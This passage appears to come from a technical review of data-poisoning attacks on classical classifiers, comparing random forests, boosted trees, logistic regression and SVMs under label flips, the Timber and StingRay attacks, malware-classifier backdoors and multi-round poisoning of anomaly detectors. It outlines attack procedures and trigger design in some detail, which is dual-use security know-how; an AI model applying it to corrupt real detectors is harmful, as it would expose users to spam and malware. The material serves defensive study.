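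Wyner and colleagues argue that boosting with large trees resists noise for much the same reason as a forest. They cite Leo Breiman's 2001 conjecture that late rounds of AdaBoost resemble random draws from a fixed collection of trees. In their test with 80 mislabelled points out of 400, AdaBoost classified 87% of the square correctly, compared with 94% for the forest and 79% for the nearest-neighbour classifier. In the test with the circle, AdaBoost and the forest had about the same error.

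More rounds also reduced the error. With 20 features and 1,000 of 5,000 labels wrong, AdaBoost misclassified 14.3% of new points after nine rounds, 1.75% after 100 and 0.08% after 1,000. Stopping early to avoid fitting the noise would have left the error higher.

These tests used trees up to eight levels deep. According to Wyner and colleagues, one-split trees would do worse because a sum of them cannot fit a wrong label without affecting a wider area. In their grid example, such a sum would get 25 cells wrong instead of five. Boosting's response to noise therefore depends on tree size as well as on the weighting.

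Gradient boosting, the most common form of boosting today, trains each new tree on the gradient of the loss. With the logistic loss, the size of a point's gradient is the difference between its label, 0 or 1, and the predicted probability, so it never exceeds 1. AdaBoost's exponential loss has no such limit. A point with a score of 5 on the wrong side has a weight of about 148 under the exponential loss and a gradient of size 0.99 under the logistic loss.

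Gradient-boosted trees should therefore suffer less from a few badly mislabelled points than AdaBoost does. But a poisoned point keeps nearly its full influence in every round until the trees fit it, while correctly classified points have less and less. Gradient boosting also commonly uses shallower trees than a forest, which, by Wyner and colleagues' argument, would spread the damage more widely. The simulations and theorems on boosting all concern random noise, so they do not show how much more damage an attacker could do by choosing the points.

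## How do the model families compare in side-by-side tests?

When experimenters flip training labels at random, random forests usually lose less accuracy than linear models, but the forests do not always end up more accurate. A simple backdoor also works on forests almost every time. All these tests poison the training data in a single batch.

The best result for forests comes from *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, by Khan and Abusaqer. They trained a 100-tree forest, a logistic regression and a linear SVM on 8,000 MNIST digits, and again on 8,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, accuracy on clean MNIST test images fell by 7.1 points for logistic regression, 5.0 for the linear SVM and 0.8 for the forest. On Fashion-MNIST, the losses were 5.0, 6.0 and 0.2 points, in the same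 order.

On the 2,000 MNIST test images, the forest made 15 more errors after the attack and logistic regression made 141 more. Each figure comes from a single run, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Chance could easily explain smaller differences, such as why the forest lost more accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with 5% of labels flipped (0.7 points) than with 20%.

### Results from four studies

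*Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models*, a preprint from July 2026, compares the same three types of model on up to 15,000 training examples and averages the results over three seeds. It uses MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photos in ten classes) and AG News (news stories on four topics). Besides random flips, it tests confidence-based flips, in which the attacker trains a stand-in model and mislabels examples that this model classifies with high confidence.

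Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023), in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, trained eight models to separate malware from harmless Windows programs. They used 216,352 files with 54 features each, and randomly flipped 10% and then 20% of the labels in each class.

*On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2022) compares a plain forest with a defence that splits the data between several forests. It includes no linear or kernel models, but its plain-forest results show the effect of random flips when there are only two classes.

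The table gives percent accuracy on clean test data before and after each attack. All the SVMs in it are linear, so it provides no evidence about Gaussian kernels.

| Study | Data (number of classes) | Labels flipped | Random forest | Logistic regression | Linear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Abusaqer | MNIST (10) | 20%, random | 94.8 → 94.0 | 90.1 → 83.0 | 84.0 → 79.1 |
| | Fashion-MNIST (10) | 20%, random | 84.6 → 84.4 | 83.0 → 78.0 | 76.7 → 70.7 |
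| *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* | MNIST (10) | 10%, random | 94.3 → 94.1 | 91.3 → 87.4 | 90.5 → 87.6 |
| | MNIST (10) | 10%, by confidence | 94.3 → 90.4 | 91.3 → 84.4 | 90.5 → 86.4 |
| | CIFAR-10 (10) | 10%, random | 41.1 → 40.9 | 35.6 → 32.4 | 32.5 → 28.5 |
| | CIFAR-10 (10) | 10%, by confidence | 41.1 → 37.0 | 35.6 → 32.7 | 32.5 → 28.7 |
| | AG News (4) | 10%, random | 76.8 → 76.3 | 88.4 → 79.6 | 87.7 → 79.1 |
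| | AG News (4) | 10%, by confidence | 76.8 → 63.1 | 88.4 → 80.8 | 87.7 → 78.0 |
| Aryal and colleagues | Windows malware (2) | 10%, random | 83.7 → 80.1 | 92.3 → 83.3 | 92.0 → 67.0 |
| | Windows malware (2) | 20%, random | 83.7 → 72.8 | 92.3 → 77.6 | 92.0 → 75.4 |
| Anisetti and colleagues | Spam (2) | 20%, random | 94.9 → 88.8 | not tested | not tested |
| | Android malware (2) | 20%, random | 98.8 → 92.2 | not tested | not tested |

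### A small loss does not mean high accuracy

The random forest lost the fewest points in eight of the ten rows that include all three models, but it was the most accurate model after the attack in only six. All six are image tasks on which the forest was also the most accurate before the attack.

In all ten rows, the model that was most accurate on clean data was also the most accurate of the three after poisoning. This probably reflects the weakness of the attacks, which flipped 10% or 20% of labels at random, more than anything about the models. By contrast, the designed attacks tested by Suya and colleagues added more than 30 points to a linear spam filter's error rate.

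On AG News, random flips lowered logistic regression's score by 8.9 points and the forest's by only 0.5, but logistic regression still finished 3.3 points ahead because it had started 11.6 points ahead. With a larger poison budget, the forest might have overtaken it. An operator choosing between them would therefore need to know roughly how much poison to expect and how often the data would be clean.

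The malware study shows even more clearly that a model can lose more accuracy than another and still finish ahead. A nearest-neighbour classifier lost 15.3 points to 20% flips, more than the forest's 10.9, but was still the most accurate of the eight models, at 82.2%. A linear model trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights a few examples at a time, lost 10.3 points, slightly less than the forest, and finished at 62.7%.

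Percentage points can also make the damage to an accurate model look small. The forest that detects Android malware lost 6.6 points of accuracy, but its error rate rose from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it made about 6.5 times as many mistakes.

### Why random flips suit a forest

Random label flips are least harmful when there are many classes, because the wrong labels are spread across several classes. With 20% of MNIST labels flipped, a group of similar images of the same digit keeps about 80% correct labels, and each of the nine wrong labels gets about 2%. With two classes, all the wrong labels are the same and make up 20% of the group.

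Suppose five training points of the same true class vote on a label, and each has a 20% chance of being flipped. A wrong label wins 5.8% of the time with two classes but only 1.4% of the time with ten, if ties are broken at random. Forests rely on many small local votes like this, so a ten-class test with random flips is close to the best case for a forest.

The results for two-class data fit this explanation. With 20% of labels flipped, Anisetti and colleagues' plain forests lost 6.0 to 7.6 points on their four datasets, compared with 0.8 or less in Khan and Abusaqer's ten-class tests. With 35% flipped, the two-class forests lost 17 to 23 points, even though almost two-thirds of the labels were still correct. The datasets also differ in size and difficulty, so the number of classes may not be the only cause. The larger losses are more relevant to spam filters and malware detectors, which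 usually have two classes.

The number of points in each local vote also affects how well a model withstands flipped labels. In *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, Paracha, Arshad and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels in a large network traffic dataset and varied the number of neighbours used by a nearest-neighbour classifier. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 73.5% with three neighbours, but only from 99.4% to 90.4% with fifteen. The theory of Ghosh and colleagues predicts that larger leaves should protect a tree from random flips in the same way.

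None of this helps much against an attacker who concentrates the wrong labels in one place. That may be why the AG News forest lost 13.7 points to confidence-based flips but only 0.5 to random ones. Logistic regression lost slightly less to confidence-based flips than to random ones (7.6 points versus 8.9).

The results give only limited support to the preprint's conclusion that linear models are preferable for systems that continuously retrain on data from users. The forest did badly on AG News, but it finished ahead of the linear models on both image collections under both attacks. On MNIST, it also lost the fewest points to confidence-based flips, by a narrow margin.

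*The robustness of popular multiclass machine learning models* (2022) also replaces random selection, using clustering to choose which labels to change. In *Data poisoning attacks against machine learning algorithms* (2022), Yerlikaya and Bahtiyar tested both random flips and flips chosen by distance on six models, including a forest, an SVM and logistic regression, with data covering spam, botnets, malware and cancer detection. Some models did better than others on almost all the datasets, but Yerlikaya and Bahtiyar stress that a model's behaviour depends heavily on the data. Paracha and colleagues quote accuracies from that study of 69.3% for the SVM and 68.2% for the forest, which show no advantage for the forest, but they don't say which dataset or poison budget the figures refer to.

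The doctoral thesis *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning* (Paracha, 2025) develops an attack that exploits outliers in data with more than two classes, and proposes a defence that cleans the data and then trains on deliberately altered examples. With 20% poison from the outlier attack, the defended forest's recall (the share of each class that it correctly identifies) stayed at 84% or above. The thesis tested the defence on forests, single trees, naive Bayes classifiers and neural networks, so these results do not show whether a forest would do better than a linear model.

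### How strong were the competing models?

A forest can look robust because the models it is compared with are badly set up. Khan and Abusaqer's linear SVM reached only 84.0% on clean MNIST, while the linear SVM in the July preprint reached 90.5% with more training data and different scaling.

Scaling may have put the linear models at a disadvantage. Khan and Abusaqer standardised the pixels for these two models, dividing each pixel's values by their standard deviation. If a pixel is blank in all but one of 8,000 images, its value in that image becomes about 89 (the square root of 8,000). A wrong label on that image can then change a linear model's weights greatly, whereas scaling does not affect a forest.

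However, scaling is probably not the main reason for the gap. The preprint scaled every pixel to between 0 and 1, and its linear SVM still lost 3.0 points and its logistic regression 3.9 under 10% random flips. The corresponding losses in Khan and Abusaqer were 3.6 and 4.2 points.

Weak regularisation may matter more. A logistic regression with ten classes and 784 pixels has 7,850 parameters, almost as many as the 8,000 training images, so it has considerable room to fit wrong labels. On AG News, with 5,000 word features and four classes, the model had about 20,000 parameters for at most 15,000 training stories. The preprint set C to 5, which penalises large weights less than scikit-learn's default of 1. Neither study reports tuning these settings, and stronger regularisation might have reduced the linear models' losses.

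The trees in the preprint's forest were also limited to ten levels, so each path could test at most ten of the 5,000 words. This limit probably explains part of the forest's low accuracy on clean AG News. A deeper forest might have come closer to the linear models' clean accuracy, but its leaves would have been smaller and therefore easier to corrupt.

The malware results are harder to interpret, because the test accuracies look wrong even without poison. The model trained by stochastic gradient descent scored 93.4% on the training files but 73.0% on the test files. Overfitting is an unlikely cause, although Aryal and colleagues attribute such gaps to it, because in scikit-learn this is a linear model with one weight per feature, so it had only 54 weights to fit about 184,000 files. A single decision tree scored 59.7% on the test files, while calling every file malware would have scored about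 65%. The training and test files probably differed in some way, perhaps in their scaling.

Some models also improved with more poisoning. The linear SVM was more accurate with 20% flips than with 10%, and a neural network rose from 71.9% on clean data to 83.3% with 10% flips. The study is therefore weak evidence both that the forest lost less accuracy and that it ended up less accurate.

Paracha and colleagues quote an accuracy of 96.5% for the same study's poisoned forest, which is misleading because it is the accuracy on the training data. The forest scored 72.8% on the test data. If the training score used the flipped labels, as the other models' scores suggest, the forest must have fitted at least four fifths of the wrong labels, and its high training score is a sign that it memorised them.

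Paracha and colleagues compared six models on four security datasets, flipping between 5% and 25% of the labels at random, and concluded that the forest was the most resilient. They report that with 15% of labels flipped on the network traffic dataset UNSW-NB15, accuracy fell by 8.5% for the forest and 15.0% for a single tree. The forest also did better than the single tree on their "adversarial success rate" at every flip rate on every dataset, which supports the idea that averaging over trees helps.

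The evidence against the SVM is much less clear. The paper defines the attack's success rate as the share of poisoned samples that the model misclassifies. At 25% flips, this rate was lower for the SVM than for the forest on two of the four datasets: 0.15 against 0.28 on UNSW-NB15, and −0.06 against 0.35 on CTU-13, another traffic dataset. The forest had the lower rate on the other two. The −0.06 doesn't fit the definition, because a share cannot be negative. The SVM's figures are also identical to those for naive Bayes, a very different classifier, on all four datasets. This looks like a copying error, so the ranking of the forest and the SVM is unreliable.

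### Splitting the data between forests

Random label flips do substantial damage to forests on two-class data, so Anisetti and colleagues tried training several forests on separate parts of the data and having them vote. With this split, each mislabelled point is in only one forest's training data.

On the spam data, a defence that used 21 forests was 90.1% accurate without poison and 90.2% accurate with 35% of the labels flipped, while the plain forest fell from 94.9% to 77.5%. Without poison, the defence was 4.8 points less accurate than the plain forest because each of its forests had only about 138 messages to learn from. The plain forest was still more accurate with 10% of the labels flipped (91.7% against 90.5%), but less accurate with 15% flipped.

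Using three forests was a better compromise for small amounts of poison. They scored 93.4% on clean spam data and 93.1% with 10% of the labels flipped. On the smallest dataset, which had 864 training examples for detecting eye disease, even 21 forests lost 9.3 points when 35% of the labels were flipped, about half as much as the plain forest lost.

The method resembles Levine and Feizi's partitioning but does not have quite the same guarantee. Anisetti and colleagues hash the points into groups, then distribute each group evenly among the forests. Adding one point can therefore move others to a different forest and change more than one vote. Label flips do not cause this problem because the hash uses only the features.

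The same experiments support the claim that extreme feature values have little effect on trees. The attacker set features to zero, swapped in values typical of the other class or pushed values outside their valid range. The attacks changed 10% to 35% of the training examples, and 10% to 35% of the features in each. On average, the plain forests lost only 0.4 points. However, the changes were random, and the experiments included no linear model for comparison.

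### The backdoor worked on every model

The forest's advantage disappeared when Khan and Abusaqer switched from label flipping to a backdoor. They put a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the bottom right corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and labelled all of these as class 0. They added the same square to test images from the other nine classes and counted how many the model assigned to class 0.

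The random forest assigned every such image to class 0 in five of the six tests and 99.2% of them in the other. Logistic regression assigned 96.7% to 98.9% of them to class 0, and the linear SVM 99.3% to 99.6%. None of the models offered useful protection, and the forest was, if anything, slightly easier to control.

The trigger suits the way trees choose splits because its corner is normally black in MNIST images. Testing whether one trigger pixel is white therefore separates the poisoned images into an almost perfectly pure group. With scikit-learn's default of 28 randomly chosen features per split, about 28% of splits can use at least one of the nine trigger pixels. A path with ten splits has about a 96% chance of including at least one split that can use a trigger pixel.

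Voting does not help because the trees all train on the same backdoor. Even the lowest budget included 400 poisoned images, and the average tree's sample contained about 250 of them. The experiment does not show how few poisoned images would have been enough.

As usual with backdoors, accuracy on clean images gave little sign of the attack. The forest's never fell by more than 0.7 points.

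## How well do forests hold against attacks designed for them?

A forest loses much more accuracy when an attacker chooses which labels to flip than when the flips are random. Flipping 10% of the training labels with Timber, the first poisoning attack designed for decision trees, lowered a forest's accuracy on spam data by 13 points. An attacker who only wants to change one prediction or plant a backdoor often needs less poison, and the locality of trees can make these attacks easier. As in the side-by-side tests, the poison was added in a single batch.

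### Why forests looked safe

Many of the strongest attacks on linear models and kernel SVMs follow a gradient, moving each poisoned point step by step in the direction that most increases the model's error. This does not work on a tree, because the attacker has no gradient to follow. A small change to one training point usually leaves every split unchanged, so the error stays the same, and when a split does change, the error jumps.

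Researchers mostly tested forests with random label flips, or with attacks that ignore how the model learns. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Calzavara and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier poisoning attack designed for trees. The forest in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* lost only 0.8 points to random flips, but it was never tested against an attacker who chose which labels to flip. A simple image backdoor fooled the same forest almost every time.

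Attackers can work around the missing gradient by trial and error, or by designing the poison on another model and hoping it also works on the target. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes a trial-and-error attack, though for evasion, where the attacker changes inputs after training. A random search using only the model's output scores worked well against XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program. On phishing data, XGBoost had a robustness score of 0.37, compared with 0.77 for a random forest.

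### How Timber chooses labels

An attacker could flip one label, retrain, measure the accuracy and undo the flip. After testing every label this way, the attacker keeps the most damaging flip and starts again. With 5,000 training points and a budget of 500 flips, this could mean training 2.5 million trees. Timber selects the same flips with less computation, because a single flip usually leaves most of a tree unchanged.

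1. Train the forest, and record at each node which training points could change label without changing that node's split.
2. For each candidate flip, follow the point down each tree to the first node where the flip might change the split. Retrain only the part of the tree below that node, then measure the accuracy of the whole forest.
3. Make the flip that costs the most accuracy, retrain the forest and repeat until the budget runs out.

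On the spam data, this cut the search from almost seven hours to about three. A faster version, which accepts the first flip in each round that lowers accuracy, took 15 minutes.

Calzavara and colleagues tested the attack on four datasets, covering molecules, wines, spam and breast tumours. The attacker knew the training data, the algorithm and its settings, but could flip labels only in the positive class. For a spam filter, this means marking spam as legitimate, which an attacker could do from a mailbox set up for the purpose.

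The table shows the effect of flipping 10% of all training labels. F1, which runs from 0 to 1, combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of actual positives that are correctly identified). The last two columns give the poisoned model's F1 with each of two defences.

| Dataset | Trees | Accuracy (%) | F1 | F1 with relabelling | F1 with bagging |
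|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 (molecules) | 7 | 96 → 88 | 0.88 → 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 14 | 99 → 86 | 0.98 → 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase | 15 | 94 → 81 | 0.92 → 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast-Cancer | 14 | 96 → 71 | 0.97 → 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

F1 falls most on Musk2, but much of the drop comes from the size of the budget. Only about 15% of the molecules are positive, so flipping 10% of all labels reverses two-thirds of the positive ones. Many groups of similar positives would then be labeled mostly negative even if the attacker had picked the labels at random. An older attack that ignores how the model learns also brought F1 down to 0.49, so using knowledge of the trees lowered it by only another 0.10.

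The Spambase results are better evidence that it matters which labels the attacker flips. The attacker flipped about a quarter of the spam labels. If those flips were scattered, most groups of similar spam messages would still have a spam majority, yet accuracy fell by 13 points. In tests by Anisetti and colleagues, flipping 10% of labels at random on spam data lowered a plain forest's accuracy by 3.2 points. The comparison is rough because those forests had different settings and the random flips affected both classes, but the difference is large.

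The worst possible attack may do more damage than Timber. Timber picks the most damaging single flip in each round without accounting for later flips, so it can miss combinations that do more harm together. On Musk2, its faster version did more damage than the standard one, lowering F1 to 0.34.

### Defences against Timber

The relabelling defence changes a training point's label to match its nearest neighbours if a large enough share of them have the same label. The bagging defence is the hash-based version proposed by Chen and colleagues, here with 5 to 40 forests, each trained on 2.5% to 20% of the data.

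Both defences helped, but on average the F1 score was still about 0.16 lower than before the attack. They worked best on the breast tumour data, where the classes are so easy to separate that a tree with a single split reaches an F1 of 0.95. On Musk2 they recovered less than half of the loss. If most positive labels are wrong, they will also be mostly wrong in most small subsets, so voting cannot correct them.

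These figures may overstate how well the defences work. Calzavara and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best F1 on validation data, and the attacker had aimed the flips at the undefended forest. On Spambase, the faster version of the attack did less damage than Timber to the undefended forest (F1 of 0.75 against 0.70), but more to the one with bagging (0.81 against 0.86). So the flips that most damage one model may not be the ones that most damage another, and an attacker who knew about the defence could choose flips with it in mind.

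### Does Timber change the ranking?

Timber shows that forests are vulnerable to poisoning, but not that they are more vulnerable than other models, because Calzavara and colleagues did not attack a linear or kernel model for comparison. Designed attacks hurt those models too, as Suya and colleagues found with their linear spam filter. However, their attacker could insert new points with chosen features, which is more powerful than flipping labels.

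The label flips designed by Xiao and colleagues are a closer match. With 10% of the labels flipped on simple artificial data, their strongest attack raised a linear SVM's error by 7.7 points and a Gaussian SVM's by 14.1. The forest's loss of 13 points on Spambase lies between the two. Different data could easily change this order, but these figures give no reason to expect that a forest would keep the large advantage it has under random flips when an attacker chooses which labels to flip.

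### Larger forests and boosted trees

The forests in these tests were small, and each tree trained on the full training set instead of the usual bootstrap sample, so every flipped label reached every tree. With bootstrap sampling, each flip reaches only about 63% of the trees, which weakens isolated flips but not groups of similar ones. Adding trees makes the vote steadier but doesn't change that percentage, so a forest of 100 trees may not resist attacks much better than one of 15.

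A larger forest would at least slow the attacker down. If the running time grows in proportion to the number of trees, the three-hour search on Spambase would take about 20 hours with 100 trees. The size of the training set matters more because, with a budget of 10%, both the number of candidate labels and the number of rounds grow with the data. Going from Spambase's 3,680 training messages to 100,000 would require about 740 times as many trial flips, and each would take longer. An attacker of a large filter would probably have to search on a sample of the data, which Calzavara and colleagues did not test.

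Timber does not work on boosted trees. A flip that changes an early tree can change all the later ones, so retraining one subtree no longer gives the right answer. Calzavara and colleagues leave this extension to future work.

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tests a simpler method on a gradient-boosted malware classifier. The attacker adds program files that were altered to fool a detector to the training data, up to a limit of 10%, without knowing what is already there. The damage varied greatly depending on which tool had altered the files.

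### When locality helps the attacker

Locality limits how far the damage spreads, but some attackers want to change predictions in only one region. Suppose a training set contains 20 correctly labelled examples of one narrow type of spam. In a fully grown tree, slightly more than 20 mislabelled copies would usually be enough to become the majority in that region, however much other data there is. That is about 0.2% of a training set of 10,000 messages, or 0.002% of a million.

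A region with no clean examples is even easier to take over, because it has no correct labels to outweigh the poisoned ones. A few copies of one poisoned point will appear in nearly every tree's bootstrap sample. If those trees give the region the poisoned label, the forest's majority vote will too.

Locality helps a targeted attacker against trees, but linear models can have a similar weakness when they have many rare features. If a word occurs in only ten messages, changing its weight affects only those ten. Changing a single prediction of a linear classifier can also take very little poison, as the two-flip example from Gupta and colleagues shows.

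### StingRay

In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) tested a targeted attack called StingRay on a random forest, two linear SVMs and a neural network. StingRay can attack any type of model and does not require control over the labels. The attacker starts with training examples that resemble the target but already have the desired label, then copies some of the target's features into them. The attacker discards any that would noticeably harm other predictions and adds the rest to the training set until the target's prediction changes.

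The forest predicted whether an organisation would suffer a data breach, using signs such as misconfigured servers and blacklisted internet addresses. In the scenario, an attacker plans to hack one organisation without triggering a warning. The attacker first gets other organisations blacklisted, ones with no reported breach, so that the forest learns to give blacklisting less weight.

The attack used 18 altered records on average, about 1.6% of the training set, and succeeded in 34% of roughly 2,000 attempts. The success rate was 63% when the attacker could change many of the blacklist features and 5% when they could change only a few. The forest kept 98% of its original F1, which was only 0.60.

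StingRay succeeded in 50% of attempts against the linear SVM that detects Android malware and 6% against the one that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit. Both models kept at least 99% of their F1. Suciu and colleagues attribute the 6% rate to features the attacker could not change, so control over the features seems to have mattered at least as much as the type of model.

One defence trains small models on separate time periods and uses their votes to flag suspicious training points. It undid 55% of the successful attacks on the forest, but reduced the forest's F1 to 91% of its original value. It also assumes that an attack affects only a few periods, which is not true of incremental poisoning.

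### Backdoors in malware classifiers

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, planted backdoors without changing any labels. Their attacker adds a trigger, a combination of feature values, to harmless files and submits them to a service that collects files for training. Antivirus tools correctly label the files as harmless, so the classifier learns to associate the trigger with harmless files and lets through malware that contains it.

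The attacker chooses the trigger by estimating how strongly each feature pushes predictions towards one class or the other. In the strongest strategy, the attacker picks important features and gives them values that do not point clearly to either class. Three or four such values together were usually enough to reach a region with no clean files. In a stealthier strategy, the attacker copies combinations that are common in harmless files, so the poison blends in but more clean data counteracts it.

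The table shows how much malware the poisoned classifiers still detected when it contained the trigger. Each figure is a percentage of the malware the clean model had detected.

| Files | Model | Strategy | Trigger features | Poison (% of training data) | Still detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows programs | Boosted trees | Strongest, any features | 8 | 1 | Under 3 |
| Windows programs | Boosted trees | Strongest, editable features only | 17 | 1 | 56 |
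| Windows programs | Boosted trees | Stealthy, editable features only | 17 | 1 | 83 |
| PDF documents | Random forest | Stealthy, editable features only | 30 | 1.5 | 21 |
| Android apps | Linear SVM | Stealthy, editable features only | 30 | 2 | 43 |

The result in the first row required 6,000 poisoned files in a training set of 600,000, and accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1 points on average. An attacker who can change any feature is unrealistic, because arbitrary changes can break a program. Severi and colleagues found 17 features that a tool could edit reliably, and the attack was much weaker when limited to those.

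The forest did worse than the linear SVM even with a smaller share of poison, but this is not a fair comparison because the datasets are very different and the attacker designed the SVM's trigger on a boosted-tree model instead of the SVM itself. The forest's results also varied widely from run to run with smaller budgets.

The forest's random choice of features at each split gives little protection against a trigger that covers 30 of the PDF data's 135 features. If each split considered 11 features, about the square root of 135, 94% of splits could use at least one trigger feature.

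Boosted trees are just as easy to backdoor when the attacker controls the labels. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) designed a trigger by following gradients on a neural network, then used it to poison XGBoost. With 1% poison, the trigger worked on 94% to 100% of inputs across five datasets, and accuracy on clean data barely changed. XGBoost did not require such a careful design, since a cruder trigger with random values in about 8% of the features worked on at least 99.7% of inputs. Against the neural network on census data, the crude trigger worked only 53% of the time, compared with 97% for the designed one.

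A trigger in an empty region is powerful but easier to find. Severi and colleagues tested a filter that uses only the 32 most important features to flag files that are easy to separate from the rest. It caught all 6,000 files poisoned with the strongest strategy, but also discarded about 11,500 harmless ones. It caught only 204 of the 6,000 files poisoned with the stealthy strategy.

In *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested eight existing defences against backdoors and found that they did not work well. They proposed compressing the feature space, which made models more robust and made some of the failed defences effective. Compression probably helps because it leaves fewer sparse regions where a few poisoned files can outnumber the clean ones.

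## What happens over many rounds of retraining?

By poisoning many rounds of retraining, an attacker can move a model further than with a single equally inconspicuous batch, and the small doses can add up to a large share of the training data. Experiments show heavy damage to SVMs and logistic regression. Few tests follow a random forest through many rounds, so predictions about forests are based mostly on how trees learn.

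### How one round helps the next

The earlier nearest-mean classifier has 100 negative training points averaging −1, 100 positive ones averaging +1, and a boundary at 0. If the operator accepts a new point labelled negative only when the current model also classifies it as negative, the most damaging point the attacker can add lies right at the boundary.

If the attacker adds 105 such points in one batch, the boundary moves to 0.26. If the attacker adds seven points in each of 15 rounds, always at the current boundary, it moves to 0.30. Each batch shifts the boundary a little, so the attacker can place the next batch a little further out. The boiling frog attack on network monitoring exploited the same feedback loop.

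In this example, the feedback loop adds only about a sixth to the damage. Most of the shift comes from the total amount of poison, so when a study reports a large loss after many rounds, the loss may reflect accumulated poison more than feedback.

### A detector with a moving centre

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how far an attacker can shift a simple anomaly detector through repeated retraining. The detector draws a sphere of radius r around the mean of its data, raises an alarm for inputs outside the sphere, and updates the mean after every point it accepts. The attacker wants it to accept an exploit that currently lies outside the sphere. They know the detector and its data, and can add points but not change existing ones.

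The best strategy is to put each point on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the exploit. The detector accepts the point, and its centre moves by r/n, where n is the number of points in the average. The edge moves too, so the next point can lie slightly further out. After i poisoned points, the centre has moved by a distance D, measured in radii:

- D ≤ ln(1 + i/n) if the detector keeps all its data, where n is the number of points it started with.
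- D = i/n if it keeps a fixed number of points, n.

The table shows how many poisoned points these formulas require when n = 1,000 and the attacker supplies all the new data.

| Distance to move the centre (radii) | Detector keeps everything | Detector keeps 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

If the detector keeps all its past training data, an attacker needs many more poisoned points to shift the sphere a long distance, but hardly any more to shift it a short one. Kloft and Laskov tested the detector on real web requests and 20 types of exploit. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the sphere, and at those distances keeping old data gives little protection.

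Changing which old point is dropped did not help much either. The attack makes the same steady progress whether the oldest point or a random one is dropped. In simulations, it also progressed steadily when the new point's nearest neighbour was dropped, although this preserves the variety of the old data. With many features, it went even faster than under the simple rule.

The attacker's share of the incoming data matters much more. Clean points pull the centre back towards its original position, and they pull harder the further it has moved. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the new points, the average push is ν and the average pull is (1 − ν)D. The two balance at

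D = ν/(1 − ν).

However long the attack lasts, an attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.05 radii on average, and one with 20% can move it by 0.25 radii. The 20 exploits required between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. For one of them, the formula gave a threshold of 15.2%, and in a simulation the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

Kloft and Laskov derived this limit for a detector with a fixed memory. A detector that keeps all its data would reach the same limit, but more slowly. In the long run, the mix of incoming data therefore matters more than the amount of stored data.

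The calculation assumes that clean traffic stays the same and that the detector keeps accepting it. In practice, some clean points fall outside the sphere once it has moved, and they stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov suggest suspending updates when the false-alarm rate exceeds a set level. If that level is 0.5% and the attacker supplies 5% of the traffic, the limit rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

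These results are unusually precise, but they cover an unsupervised detector that weights every point equally. SVMs, logistic regression and trees weight points differently.

### Fifteen rounds of chronic poisoning

In *BEBP*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) followed six supervised classifiers through 15 rounds of what they call chronic poisoning. The classifiers separate normal network traffic from attacks. The attacker knows the training data and can check how the current model classifies a point, but does not need to know the model's type. Each round works as follows.

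1. Take random subsets of the normal training data, and find the points on the edge of each subset.
2. Push each of these points outwards in small steps. If the current model classifies it as an attack, step back and continue with steps a third as long.
3. Add the points that end up close to the boundary, still on the normal side, to the training data as normal traffic.
4. Retrain the model, and repeat the process against the new boundary.

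Li and colleagues used three datasets and repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives accuracy in percent on evaluation data from the same source as the training data.

| Model | NSL-KDD, start | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 | KDDCUP99, start → round 15 | Kyoto 2006+, start → round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 85.4 | 88.2 | 80.5 | 73.2 | 97.9 → 81.2 | 98.3 → 54.2 |
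| Linear SVM | 95.8 | 87.6 | 78.3 | 68.8 | 98.1 → 72.8 | 98.9 → 53.8 |
| Gaussian SVM | 95.8 | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.6 | 98.1 → 74.6 | 98.2 → 53.6 |
| Polynomial SVM | 89.2 | 82.3 | 72.3 | 39.0 | 92.9 → 39.9 | 93.2 → 41.3 |
| Sigmoid SVM | 95.1 | 80.9 | 76.8 | 52.1 | 96.4 → 70.1 | 97.3 → 47.9 |
| Naive Bayes | 89.0 | 77.3 | 66.9 | 61.6 | 92.6 → 36.8 | 95.4 → 57.0 |

About 71% of the NSL-KDD evaluation data consists of attacks, so a model that labeled all traffic as attacks would be 71% accurate. After 15 rounds, only logistic regression was still more accurate than that. If the polynomial SVM still classified all normal traffic correctly, its 39% accuracy means it detected only 14% of attacks.

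The polynomial kernel was the worst of the four SVM kernels on every dataset. Neither the linear nor the Gaussian SVM was consistently better. The linear SVM finished 8 points ahead of the Gaussian on NSL-KDD, 2 points behind on KDDCUP99, and tied with it on Kyoto 2006+. Logistic regression lost the fewest points on NSL-KDD and KDDCUP99. On Kyoto 2006+, naive Bayes lost the fewest (38), while logistic regression lost 44, about as many as the linear and Gaussian SVMs.

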